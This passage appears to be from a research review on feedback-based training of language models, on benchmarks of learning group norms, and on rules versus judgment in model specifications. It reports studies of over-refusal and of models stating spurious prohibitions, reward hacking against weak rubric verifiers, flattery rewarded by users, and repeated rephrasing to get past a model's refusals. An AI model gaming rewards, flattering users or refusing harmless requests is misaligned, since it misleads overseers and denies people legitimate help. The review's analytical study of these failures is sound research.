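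Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of doing this. In the first, called self-distillation, the model writes an answer, receives a written critique and revises. The algorithm then trains the model to produce good revised answers in response to the original request, without the critique. It compares the reward for each revision with the average reward for the first attempts. A very helpful critique would make all the revisions equally good, so comparing them with one another would leave nothing to learn. The second method combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the critique.

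The learner was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model wrote the critiques. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, accuracy was 37% with ordinary GRPO, 80% with self-distillation and 88% with predicting critiques. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On one test, for example, accuracy rose from 53% to 55% with self-distillation and 57% with predicting critiques. On a creative writing test scored out of 10 by a language model, the score rose from 6.8 to 8.8 with self-distillation and 8.4 with predicting critiques.

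The critic's superior knowledge could explain some of this. Song and colleagues partly addressed that by replacing the critiques with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from a critic no better than itself, or from an irritated user who is wrong. Another problem with training on ordinary users' reactions is that users may reward flattery.

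*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses criticism to find the faulty words in a model's answer. After the model answers and receives feedback, it goes over the same answer with the feedback in view. At each word, the algorithm compares the probabilities the model gives now with those it gave before. In one example, a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, then says that the list shouldn't include n. With that comment in view, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the program that sets the end of the list, while the probabilities for most of the rest hardly change. Training moves the original probabilities toward the revised ones.

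On a set of programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The richer feedback helped on its own, since the method still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the word-by-word signal into a single number for each answer. Keeping the word-by-word detail helped further. The extra computation was modest, but the learner has to be able to use the feedback, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with this method than with GRPO.

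These methods preserve what was wrong much better than how serious it was. A critique of the misspelling and a critique of the insinuation can each lead to a clean draft. In Song and colleagues' first method, how strongly the model is trained toward that draft depends on the difference in reward. In Hübotter and colleagues' method, it depends on how much the feedback changes the probabilities of particular words, and a spelling correction may change them more than a remark about tone. If the manager adds that the insinuation could ruin a working relationship, the model may learn something about its importance, but neither method guarantees this. A developer who cares about severity would still need a reward that measures it.

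### Does finer feedback improve behavior or give models more to exploit?

The gains from written criticism, and to some extent from rated strength, suggest finer feedback can improve behavior. But a model can learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A detailed reward creates more opportunities for this because it has more parts that can be wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this happens with rubrics. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier, and had three more capable models check the verifier's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. With the weak verifier, the share of these criteria that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. For instance,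 the verifier might accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

A better verifier did not fix faults in the rubrics. After a model was trained with the strong verifier in medicine, judges who used the rubric preferred its answer on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

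This imbalance may not have caused the decline, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with different rubrics and ran each configuration only once. But the imbalance is a particular concern for speech norms, many of which are about what not to say. A developer can easily list what a congratulatory note should include, but not every way it might belittle someone.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give small additions to a reward an unexpectedly large effect. Suppose a developer adds a minor bonus for brevity. If all the answers in a group are wrong, only the bonus differs between them, so a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage just for being short, as *EFRame* (2025) explains. The paper favors simple right-or-wrong rewards where possible. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which language model agents received a small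 extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the division scaled this small reward up to full strength, and training collapsed. Both papers give developers reason to check how the algorithm will scale a reward before adding detail to it.

Coarse feedback can also be exploited. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gao and others, who optimized language models against reward models learned from comparisons. Beyond a certain point, the quality of the replies fell as measured by a more trustworthy reward model. This is a reason to expect any fixed reward to become less reliable as training continues, so the risk of exploitation does not justify going back to comparisons.

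Researchers are trying several defenses for rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't settle on a template that satisfies the full list. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in the judging model to detect when a learner starts to exploit them.

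Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming, medicine and science, and none of the experiments tests whether a model learns to treat an insinuation as worse than a misspelling. A developer could test that by training one model on comparisons and another on severity ratings, using drafts like the promotion notes for both. She could then count each kind of fault in new drafts and ask people who haven't seen the rubric which notes they would rather receive.

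## Can models learn a group's norms from its reactions?

Suppose a company adds a chatbot to the work chat where someone typed "that's a dumb question". The chatbot can probably already predict that the remark would offend people in most offices. But it can't predict in advance that this team answers questions in a single line or meets bad news with a joke. It would have to learn such norms from how people write and how they react when someone breaks one.

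Many tests of models' social knowledge cover only norms common enough to appear in the training text. For the template's claim about context to hold, a model must also learn norms it has not seen before. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can do this, mostly within a conversation or a simulation, while the model's weights stay fixed.

### Knowing the common norms

Models can predict common American norms very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or cursing in church. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for every scenario.

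The model's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, closer to the group's average than any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the predictions, and the model still beat 553 people. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

But the models predicted an average, while each participant gave her own opinion. Someone who sees nothing wrong with bringing a dog to church would count as inaccurate even if she knew that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues argue that people judging appropriateness are largely reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That is partly right, but they accept that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too. The result shows that models predict the average well, but not that they predict it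 better than people would.

The models also made some of the same mistakes. Participants rated mumbling at the movies 4.00 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 1.27, and the other three models' predictions were also at least two points too low. Mumbling may be the most considerate way to say something in a cinema, even though it sounds bad in general. Across all scenarios, the errors of any two models were positively correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so asking a second model would often fail to catch the first one's mistake.

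Strimling and colleagues conclude that a system can learn norms from text alone, which slightly overstates the case because developers had also trained these models on human feedback. But probably no one had ever reprimanded GPT-4.5 for cursing in church, so it must have learned most of these norms from other people's accounts. This fits the evidence that children can learn a norm without being sanctioned themselves.

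Models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, then compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at 43 to 49% of their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more tolerant of a given behavior. The correlation between estimates and survey results, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless, averaged between 0.23 and 0.33.

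The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on these. They did poorly on ordinary behaviors such as talking, which suggests they may struggle with speech norms. Prompting in the local language helped only modestly. For example, none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

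The survey used convenience samples in which 70% of people were students, so its results may be inaccurate for some societies. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved its accuracy.

When the researchers did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match. A model that brings these assumptions to an unfamiliar group will need the group's reactions to correct them.

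### Group chats with a hidden norm

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether a model notices such reactions by adding it to a simulated group chat as a newcomer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the other three or four members, who share a norm that the newcomer has to work out. In one chat, students discuss their exam results and respond to bad grades with dark humor, so a sympathetic message would be out of place. At each step the newcomer can write a message, react with an emoji or stay silent.

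If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others show disapproval in one of six ways. They may react with a skull or an eye-roll emoji, ignore the message, make an oblique remark, say directly what was wrong, change the subject or parody the offender. People might react in much the same ways in the work chat.

The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, one group expects short answers and another expects full ones. This prevents a model from scoring well just because its usual style suits the group, since the same style will fail in the opposite group.

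Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 chats with each of six models. They counted a repair if, within three turns of a sanction, the model apologized, took back what it had said or switched to a more suitable style. Claude Opus 4.7 made a repair in 84.3% of the chats in which the group sanctioned it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. The other four models ranged from 71.9% for Gemma 3-27B to 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1.

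The repair rate also depended on the kind of sanction. Across models, it was 80.4% after a direct callout and 61.4% after mockery. In the Dutch diary study by Molho and colleagues, people confronted the offender in only 35% of cases, so models seem to respond best to a kind of sanction that people often avoid.

A repair doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned the norm, because an apology counts as a repair and a model can apologize without understanding the norm. The judge's labels can also be doubtful. In one sample chat, software engineers are dealing with a fault, and the group's norm is to answer factual questions in one word or one line. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a 15-word sentence, which the judge labels a breach. A colleague moves on to the next task without replying, which counts as a sanction. The model's next message counts as a concise repair, even though it is longer than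 the one labeled a breach. Nothing in the chat shows that the model noticed being ignored.

To measure learning more directly, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often each model had seen others follow the norm before it first broke the norm itself, and how many of its later actions were also breaches. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to commit fewer later breaches when it had seen more examples first (a rank correlation of −0.33), as did Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24). The other four models showed no such relationship.

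The two strongest models probably did learn something from the examples. A model tends to take longer to break a norm that suits its usual style, so it sees more examples before its first breach and commits fewer breaches afterward. This could explain the result without any learning, but it should apply to the other four models as well.

All six models had trouble with groups that used formal address. They followed norms of informal address 99.3% of the time but norms of formal address only 64.3% of the time. They were also better at giving full answers than short ones (91.3% and 81.7%). These look like habits from training that persist when everyone else in the chat behaves differently.

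Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the group and judged the results, which may have favored Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison between sanctions is also less reliable because, by Gemini 3 Flash's own judgment, the group gave the kind of sanction the scenario called for in only 71.6% of the chats with a breach. Some of the "mockery" may therefore have been something else. Each chat had one norm and lasted at most eight turns. No people took the test, so it isn't clear whether 84.3% is better or worse than a human newcomer would do.

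### Why researchers test with silly rules

Short answers and dark humor are realistic norms, but models have read about both. A model that switches to dark humor may have recognized a familiar kind of group and recalled its norm instead of learning it. Researchers can make this much less likely by using rules that hardly anyone would have written about, such as replacing the word "and" with "drendal". A model that follows such a rule almost certainly learned it from the group.

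Real groups have arbitrary rules too. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) wrote about the value of "silly rules", which Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading the Room* as arbitrary norms that don't affect anyone's material well-being but that groups enforce vigorously, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. *Reading the Room* considers these rules essential to the stability of a system of norms. One possible reason is that breaking a silly rule harms nobody, so anyone who objects is showing that the group cares about its rules, which is useful to know before a more important rule is at stake. Köster and colleagues (2022) reported that such rules helped artificial agents learn both to comply with norms and to enforce them.

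The drawback is that silly rules remove knowledge that would normally help. A visitor who gets a frown in a library can guess that she is being too loud. With "drendal" she has only the group's behavior to go on, so a low score on silly rules may understate how well a model would learn a more sensible norm. The score would better indicate how well a model learns norms that really are arbitrary, such as which words are slurs.

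### A wording rule enforced by silence

Wynn and colleagues test silly rules in a discussion among three models. Two know a rule about wording, but the newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), does not. The group works through 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which makes the newcomer more likely to answer correctly. If the message breaks the rule, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the questions go on.

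The 48 rules include adding a lightning-bolt emoji, beginning with "Great question!" and using the word "true" exactly twice. The silence shows that something was wrong but not what, much as when the mother withheld the milk until her daughter asked properly.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten discussions. It almost never learned the rule, even when Wynn and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly.

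Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the group's norm before the others see it. The module can run on a stronger model than the newcomer. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** shows the module some past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- **Infer + Edit** has the module state the rule first and then apply it to the draft.
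- **Contrastive** compares messages that follow the rule with the newcomer's rejected ones and looks for the difference.
- **Theory of Mind** has the module infer what each member of the group believes the rule to be, then combine these guesses into one.

Direct Edit was the most reliable, following the rule about 61% of the time on average, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the underlying model. It followed the rule 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If Infer + Edit states the wrong rule, every later edit will be wrong too.

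Rules that required only inserting something small, such as a symbol or emoji, were the easiest, at 61% on average. Rules that required using a word an exact number of times reached only 17%, though some of the shortfall is probably a failure to count. Surface details also made a surprising difference. In one configuration, the module began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the rule required that word.

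Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit structure for reasoning about norms. The modules helped, but they also had better instructions. The prompt for the newcomer with only a memory didn't mention a rule, and said to find "constructive ways" to restart the discussion if others avoided it. The prompts for three of the modules mention a hidden rule or criterion, and two of these suggest looking for required words or symbols. The fourth module, Direct Edit, has instructions to match the other members' messages. Testing a newcomer with only a memory and the same hint would show how much of the improvement came from the structure.

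### Copying habits that nobody enforces

To follow a group's norms without imitating everything its members do, a newcomer has to tell norms from habits. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members habits that the group did not enforce. For example, the group might enforce a rule to include a smiley face, while one member also writes in lowercase and another often uses exclamation marks.

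The modules copied the habits along with the rule. The better a module followed the rule, the more habits it tended to copy, and in many cases modules copied habits more often than they followed the rule. In one example, the rule was only to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The modules that looked at how the group treated the newcomer copied habits somewhat less.

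This can be rational, because a newcomer who doesn't know which habits matter will avoid trouble by adopting them all, if doing so has no drawback. An experiment is therefore more telling when copying does have a drawback. Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Information about the limit was available to both the newcomer and the module. A newcomer who copied the sonnet would have little room left for the answer or the rule.

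Accuracy and rule-following both fell sharply with nearly all combinations of module and model. Even with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half. The fall was steepest for the modules that had copied most in the earlier experiment, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage. They contrast this with children, who copy fewer useless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

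The instructions again explain some of this. The Direct Edit module was instructed to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, and a sonnet before every answer is such a pattern, so a module that added one was following its instructions. That explanation doesn't apply to the Contrastive module, which was instructed to give the minimal rule that would explain why the group rejected some messages. Its failure is better evidence that the models could not separate rules from habits, at least among the mostly small models in this experiment.

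### Rules of movement

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on rules that have nothing to do with wording. Hadfield, who has argued that AI agents need normative competence, co-wrote both this paper and *Reading the Room*. The model is a newcomer in a simulated café, where it moves around a grid with five to nine others and has an errand, such as going to the counter and then leaving. One of 50 silly rules applies, such as leaving by the left door, pausing after every move or queuing in a zigzag. Whenever anyone breaks the rule, a red X appears on them for one step. At least one of the others breaks it regularly, so the newcomer can learn from the sanctions others receive as well as from its own.

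The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and at each step it writes down its current guess. Li and colleagues then test it with its last guess, both in the same café and in a new place, such as a bank or a library. To succeed, it must finish its errand without breaking the rule once. They designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks it, which means a model can't succeed by ignoring the rule.

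| | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Errand completion in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best attempt at each rule) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not finding the rule. Models that found a rule could usually apply it elsewhere, since scores fell only slightly in new places. Four small open-weight models scored between 0 and 3.3% in the café. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

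The human figure of 88% can overstate how well a typical person did, because Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per rule. If every attempt had the same 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.41)⁴ ≈ 0.88. Equal chances are a simplification, but the calculation shows that the average person may have done no better than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues say they included people to check that the rules could be learned, not to measure typical human ability.

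### Learning from other people's sanctions

The models' guesses about the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all after others followed it. By contrast, most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody was allowed within six squares of someone from a different group. Over the next 56 steps, others made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none of those moves got a red X. The model did not drop the rule until it got a red X itself.

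This was overwhelming evidence. In NormGym every breach brings a sanction, so a single unpunished breach of a supposed rule shows that the rule doesn't exist. A model might not assume this, since people let many breaches pass. But even if the group punished only one breach in 20, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be 0.95¹⁷³, about 1 in 7,000. The evidence on children suggested that the absence of sanctions could help a learner discard rules that don't exist, but this model did not use it that way.

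As a result, models can end up with too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often stated four or more at the end of a run, and 43% of them were spurious, meaning neither part of the real rule nor implied by it. In one case it described a queue correctly but also claimed that some areas were off limits to everyone. Extra prohibitions like these seldom cause a breach, so they don't lower the score much, but they make the model avoid harmless things, similar to over-refusal in conversation.

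Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement learning programs from scratch, one for each rule. A program gained 10 points for each part of its errand and lost 20 for breaking the rule and 5 for bumping into someone. Without these penalties, one type of program completed its errand in every café test, but did so without breaking the rule in only 6.7% of them. With the penalties, it completed the errand without breaking the rule in 8.0% of tests, and its overall completion rate fell to 10.7%. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and in 19% of the tests it did nothing else. It seems to have learned that doing nothing is safe, but not what it had done wrong. These programs are far simpler than language models, but they show what can happen when a sanction only lowers a score.

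### Can training help?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. They trained one version to identify the rule from a list, another to choose a permitted move, and another to judge whether someone else's move would break the rule. The best version was trained on both choosing and judging moves, and its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7%.

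With 17 rules and three tests of each, 13.7% is 7 successes out of 51. The next best version had 2, so the ranking of the methods could easily be due to chance. The models did get much better at the exercises themselves. For example, accuracy at judging other people's moves rose from 53% to 80% on rules that the model had not practiced. But when the model had to learn a rule by taking part, seeing others sanctioned still hardly changed its beliefs. A model that can judge a move when asked evidently won't always use the same evidence while carrying out an errand.

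This is weak evidence about training in general, because the model had only 4 billion parameters and similar models scored close to zero on the test without training. Nobody in this experiment trained a model as capable as Claude Opus 5, which already learned more than half of the rules.

### Why did one test find much more copying than the other?

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just imitating others. They chose eight rules that it had followed perfectly and gave everyone else in the café an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move or always using the same exit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the rules. Its score fell on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the others' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

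Li and colleagues conclude that imitation does not generally explain the model's success. The two tests measure different things, which may explain why this conclusion seems to contradict *Reading the Room*. Wynn and colleagues recorded every habit the newcomer copied, even if the newcomer also followed the rule. Li and colleagues recorded whether the model finished its errand without breaking the rule. A model that paused needlessly after every move would take longer but could still score 100%, so NormGym could miss the harmless copying that was common in *Reading the Room*.

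The eight rules tested were also ones that GPT-5.6 Sol had already followed perfectly. It had presumably understood them, and a distracting habit is less likely to mislead a model about a rule it finds easy. The test doesn't show whether such a habit would mislead it about the many rules it found hard.

Differences between the models probably matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in most of the modules. But in *Reading the Room*, the modules that were best at following rules also copied the most, so stronger models may not copy less. The sanctions also differed. A red X appears immediately on whoever broke the rule, so it is fairly easy to see which move was at fault, whereas "no response" could be a reaction to anything in a message of up to 200 words.

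However, everyone in NormGym had the same habit, which should make it look more like a norm than the quirks of individual members in the discussions. It is therefore mildly encouraging that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly coped. To find out whether it really copied less, Li and colleagues could count how often it paused unnecessarily in their recordings.

### Telling a model the rule

A model that learns mainly from being sanctioned has to offend each new group at least once. If it doesn't retain the lesson after the conversation ends, it may offend the same group again the next day. This is a minor problem for a new employee, because she joins few teams and remembers what happened. A chatbot may join thousands of groups, so its mistakes add up even if each is minor.

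The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest a simpler approach for norms that people can put into words. Knowing the rule more than doubled the model's score, so a team that wants one-line answers would do better to request them in the chatbot's instructions than to ignore its long answers. The team could also let the chatbot ask what the norm is. Neither test shows whether a model would know when to ask, because the newcomer in NormGym could only move or wait, and the one in *Reading the Room* would have received no reply.

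Neither approach works for norms that people follow but can't state, though people can often still point to a message that broke one. The repair rates in SCENE suggest that they should do this openly rather than by joking at the model's expense, because a model is more likely to miss the point of a joke.

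## When should a model judge the setting, and when should it follow a fixed rule?

A team that wants one-line answers from a chatbot can write that as a rule. A rule about insults is harder to get right. People sometimes ask a chatbot to roast them, meaning to insult them for fun, and a chatbot that answers with compliments hasn't done what they asked. An office worker might want a roast of her colleague Dana to read at Dana's farewell party, where the jokes could seem affectionate or could humiliate her. If a ten-year-old asks a school's tutoring program to roast him, most teachers would want it to decline.

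A developer can train a model to tell these settings apart, or give it a fixed rule such as "never insult anyone". That rule is right for the tutoring program, wrong for the adult who asked for a roast, and debatable for Dana. But for some requests, such as how to build a bomb, few people would want a chatbot to consider the setting.

### Training a model to use the setting

A model can learn that the same words are fine in one setting and not in another only if the reward depends on the setting. Suppose judges compare an insulting reply and a polite reply to the question "What do you think of my haircut?" A tenth of the comparisons come from comedy apps, where judges prefer the insult 90% of the time. Elsewhere, they prefer it only 5% of the time. If the reward model's input doesn't include the setting, it learns only that judges chose the insult 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the time.

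The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the insult's reward about 1.9 below the polite reply's in every setting (ln(0.135 / 0.865)). A reward model given the setting would put the insult about 2.2 above the polite reply in comedy apps (ln(0.9 / 0.1)) and about 2.9 below it elsewhere. The reward model without the setting would train a chatbot never to insult anyone, even though the comedy judges overwhelmingly wanted it to.

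The developer therefore has to show both the judges and the reward model the setting, which is mainly the earlier conversation and the system message (the instructions a business writes for its chatbot). Including the same pair of replies in the training data under two system messages, with opposite preferences, also helps, because a reward model that ignores the setting can't fit both. The reward model might still learn the wrong cue, for example that the word "comedy" makes insults acceptable, and the chatbot may then insult someone who wants a refund from a comedy club. Adding a few examples of that kind to the training data would help correct this.

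Businesses and users can also tell the model what they want, so that it doesn't have to guess. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Neither businesses nor users can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. The other policies are defaults of varying strength. The model can depart from a default about tone if the context suggests that the user would like something else. It should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, because OpenAI thinks these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user's request outranks the default against abusive language, so a model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it.

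To train a model to treat defaults this way, a developer can pair one request with different system messages and reward the reply that fits each. The developer would reward a roast under the comedy app's instructions and penalize it under the tutoring company's. Explicit instructions also let people check later why the chatbot behaved as it did. But the business has to anticipate the issue, and users can lie. A ten-year-old can say he is forty, and the model usually can't check.

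### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal happens when training teaches a model to react to the topic or wording of a request regardless of the setting. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because "kill" is a violent word. If the training data contain many harmful requests and few harmless ones that resemble them, a model can earn a high reward by refusing everything that sounds similar.

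How cautious a model should be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from helping with a harmful one, and B the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + H).

If a cruel roast does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the model should refuse only when the chance of cruelty is above one in five. A few details about Dana and the party could easily move the probability across that line, so the setting matters a great deal. If instructions for a weapon could do a million times more harm than good, the model should refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above about one in a million. Hardly anything a user could type would make a developer confident that the chance was lower than that. A fixed rule against giving such instructions therefore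 loses little, because a model that judged each case well would nearly always refuse anyway. Over-refusal comes from applying something like the one-in-a-million threshold to requests like the roast.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now treat excessive caution as a fault. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the risks of being too cautious "just as real" as the risks of being harmful. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Helping with the plan complies with the Spec, but first asking the user to justify the business ethically violates it. Asking for a justification isn't a refusal, but it would annoy many of the people who are annoyed by refusals.

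A test with only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The simple programs in NormGym that learned to stand still avoided penalties in a similar way. A useful test also has to include harmless requests that look harmful and count how many the model refuses.

In 2025 OpenAI began basing its safety training on whether the model's reply is safe, an approach it calls safe-completions. Previously the model learned to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. Suppose a novelist asks how one of her characters could poison a rival. Under the older approach, the model has to decide whether a question about poisoning is acceptable. With safe-completions, it can describe the victim's symptoms and the detective's mistakes but leave out the substance and the dose. It doesn't need to know whether she is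 really a novelist, because the reply would be of little use to a poisoner.

This works well when a reply can leave out the dangerous part and still be useful. It helps less with roasts, because the insults the office worker asks for are the same ones that might hurt Dana. For many speech norms, the model has to judge the setting.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometers an hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves part of that decision until a case comes up. For a chatbot, "never use profanity" is a rule, and "use language that suits the setting" is a standard.

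A rule costs more to write, because its author has to think through many cases beforehand. A standard costs more to apply, because drivers, police officers and judges each have to work out what is reasonable. The usual economic argument therefore favors rules for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. A chatbot with millions of users might seem to be an ideal candidate for rules, but the sums come out differently for a machine. The total cost of either approach is roughly

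W + n × (a + e),

where W is the cost of writing it, n is the number of cases, a is the cost of applying it to one case, and e is the average cost of errors per case. When n is very large, W hardly matters, and the choice depends on a + e.

Applying a standard in court is expensive because lawyers and judges are expensive. A language model needs only a little extra computation to consider the setting. Suppose this adds 0.1 cents per reply, a fixed rule gives the wrong result in 2% of cases and judgment in 0.5%, and each error wastes 20 cents' worth of a user's time. The rule then costs 0.3 cents more per reply in errors and saves only 0.1 cents in computation, so judgment is cheaper whether there are a million replies or a billion. These numbers are invented, but they show that a huge number of users isn't in itself a reason to prefer rules. How often the model judges badly and how bad the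 results are matter much more.

Fixed rules also make a model's behavior more predictable. A tutoring company wants to know before launch that its chatbot will not swear at a child, and checking for forbidden words is easier than checking whether the language always suits the setting. OpenAI also argues that specific guidance makes a model respond more consistently to similar requests, since the model rarely has information about a user's full situation or the safeguards outside the conversation.

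A chatbot also faces repeated attempts at persuasion, which few officials do. A driver gets one chance to persuade a police officer that his speed was reasonable, but a user can put the same request to a chatbot in a thousand different ways. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the model's judgment, a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. He can then publish the wording that worked. Users have much less to gain from arguing that their case is special if the rule allows no exceptions.

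Even so, a strict rule protects only against persuasion. A user can still disguise a forbidden request or split it into pieces that each look harmless, and the model needs judgment to recognize what he is doing. For some speech norms, manipulation hardly matters, because a user who tricks a chatbot into insulting him, for example, has achieved very little.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the ground

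Both companies combine fixed limits with judgment. Askell and colleagues see many of the same advantages in rules that lawyers do, such as making violations easier to spot and models harder to manipulate. They think clear rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Otherwise they prefer to cultivate judgment, much as an employer trusts an experienced professional to work without a checklist. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behavior far beyond the cases the rule was meant for.

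Anthropic sets a few absolute limits, which it calls hard constraints. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect these even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. Even if a user with a thousand arguments wins the debate, the model isn't entitled to make an exception.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on who is giving the instructions. It doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent model needs only a goal like "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a right answer, but it doesn't determine which trade-off a model should make when people's values conflict.

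This argument implies that some rules should be dropped as models improve and others should be kept. Earlier models needed guidance to show their work before answering a problem that required calculation, while current models learn to do so in reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company removed outdated guidance in August 2026 that was written for models that did not yet reason before answering. Improving models would not settle whether a chatbot should insult a consenting adult, because people would still disagree about that even if the jokes got better.

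On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style rules and added a default to follow relevant social norms. It also added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. A model may take a particular side if a user explicitly asks, but it should not do so just because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

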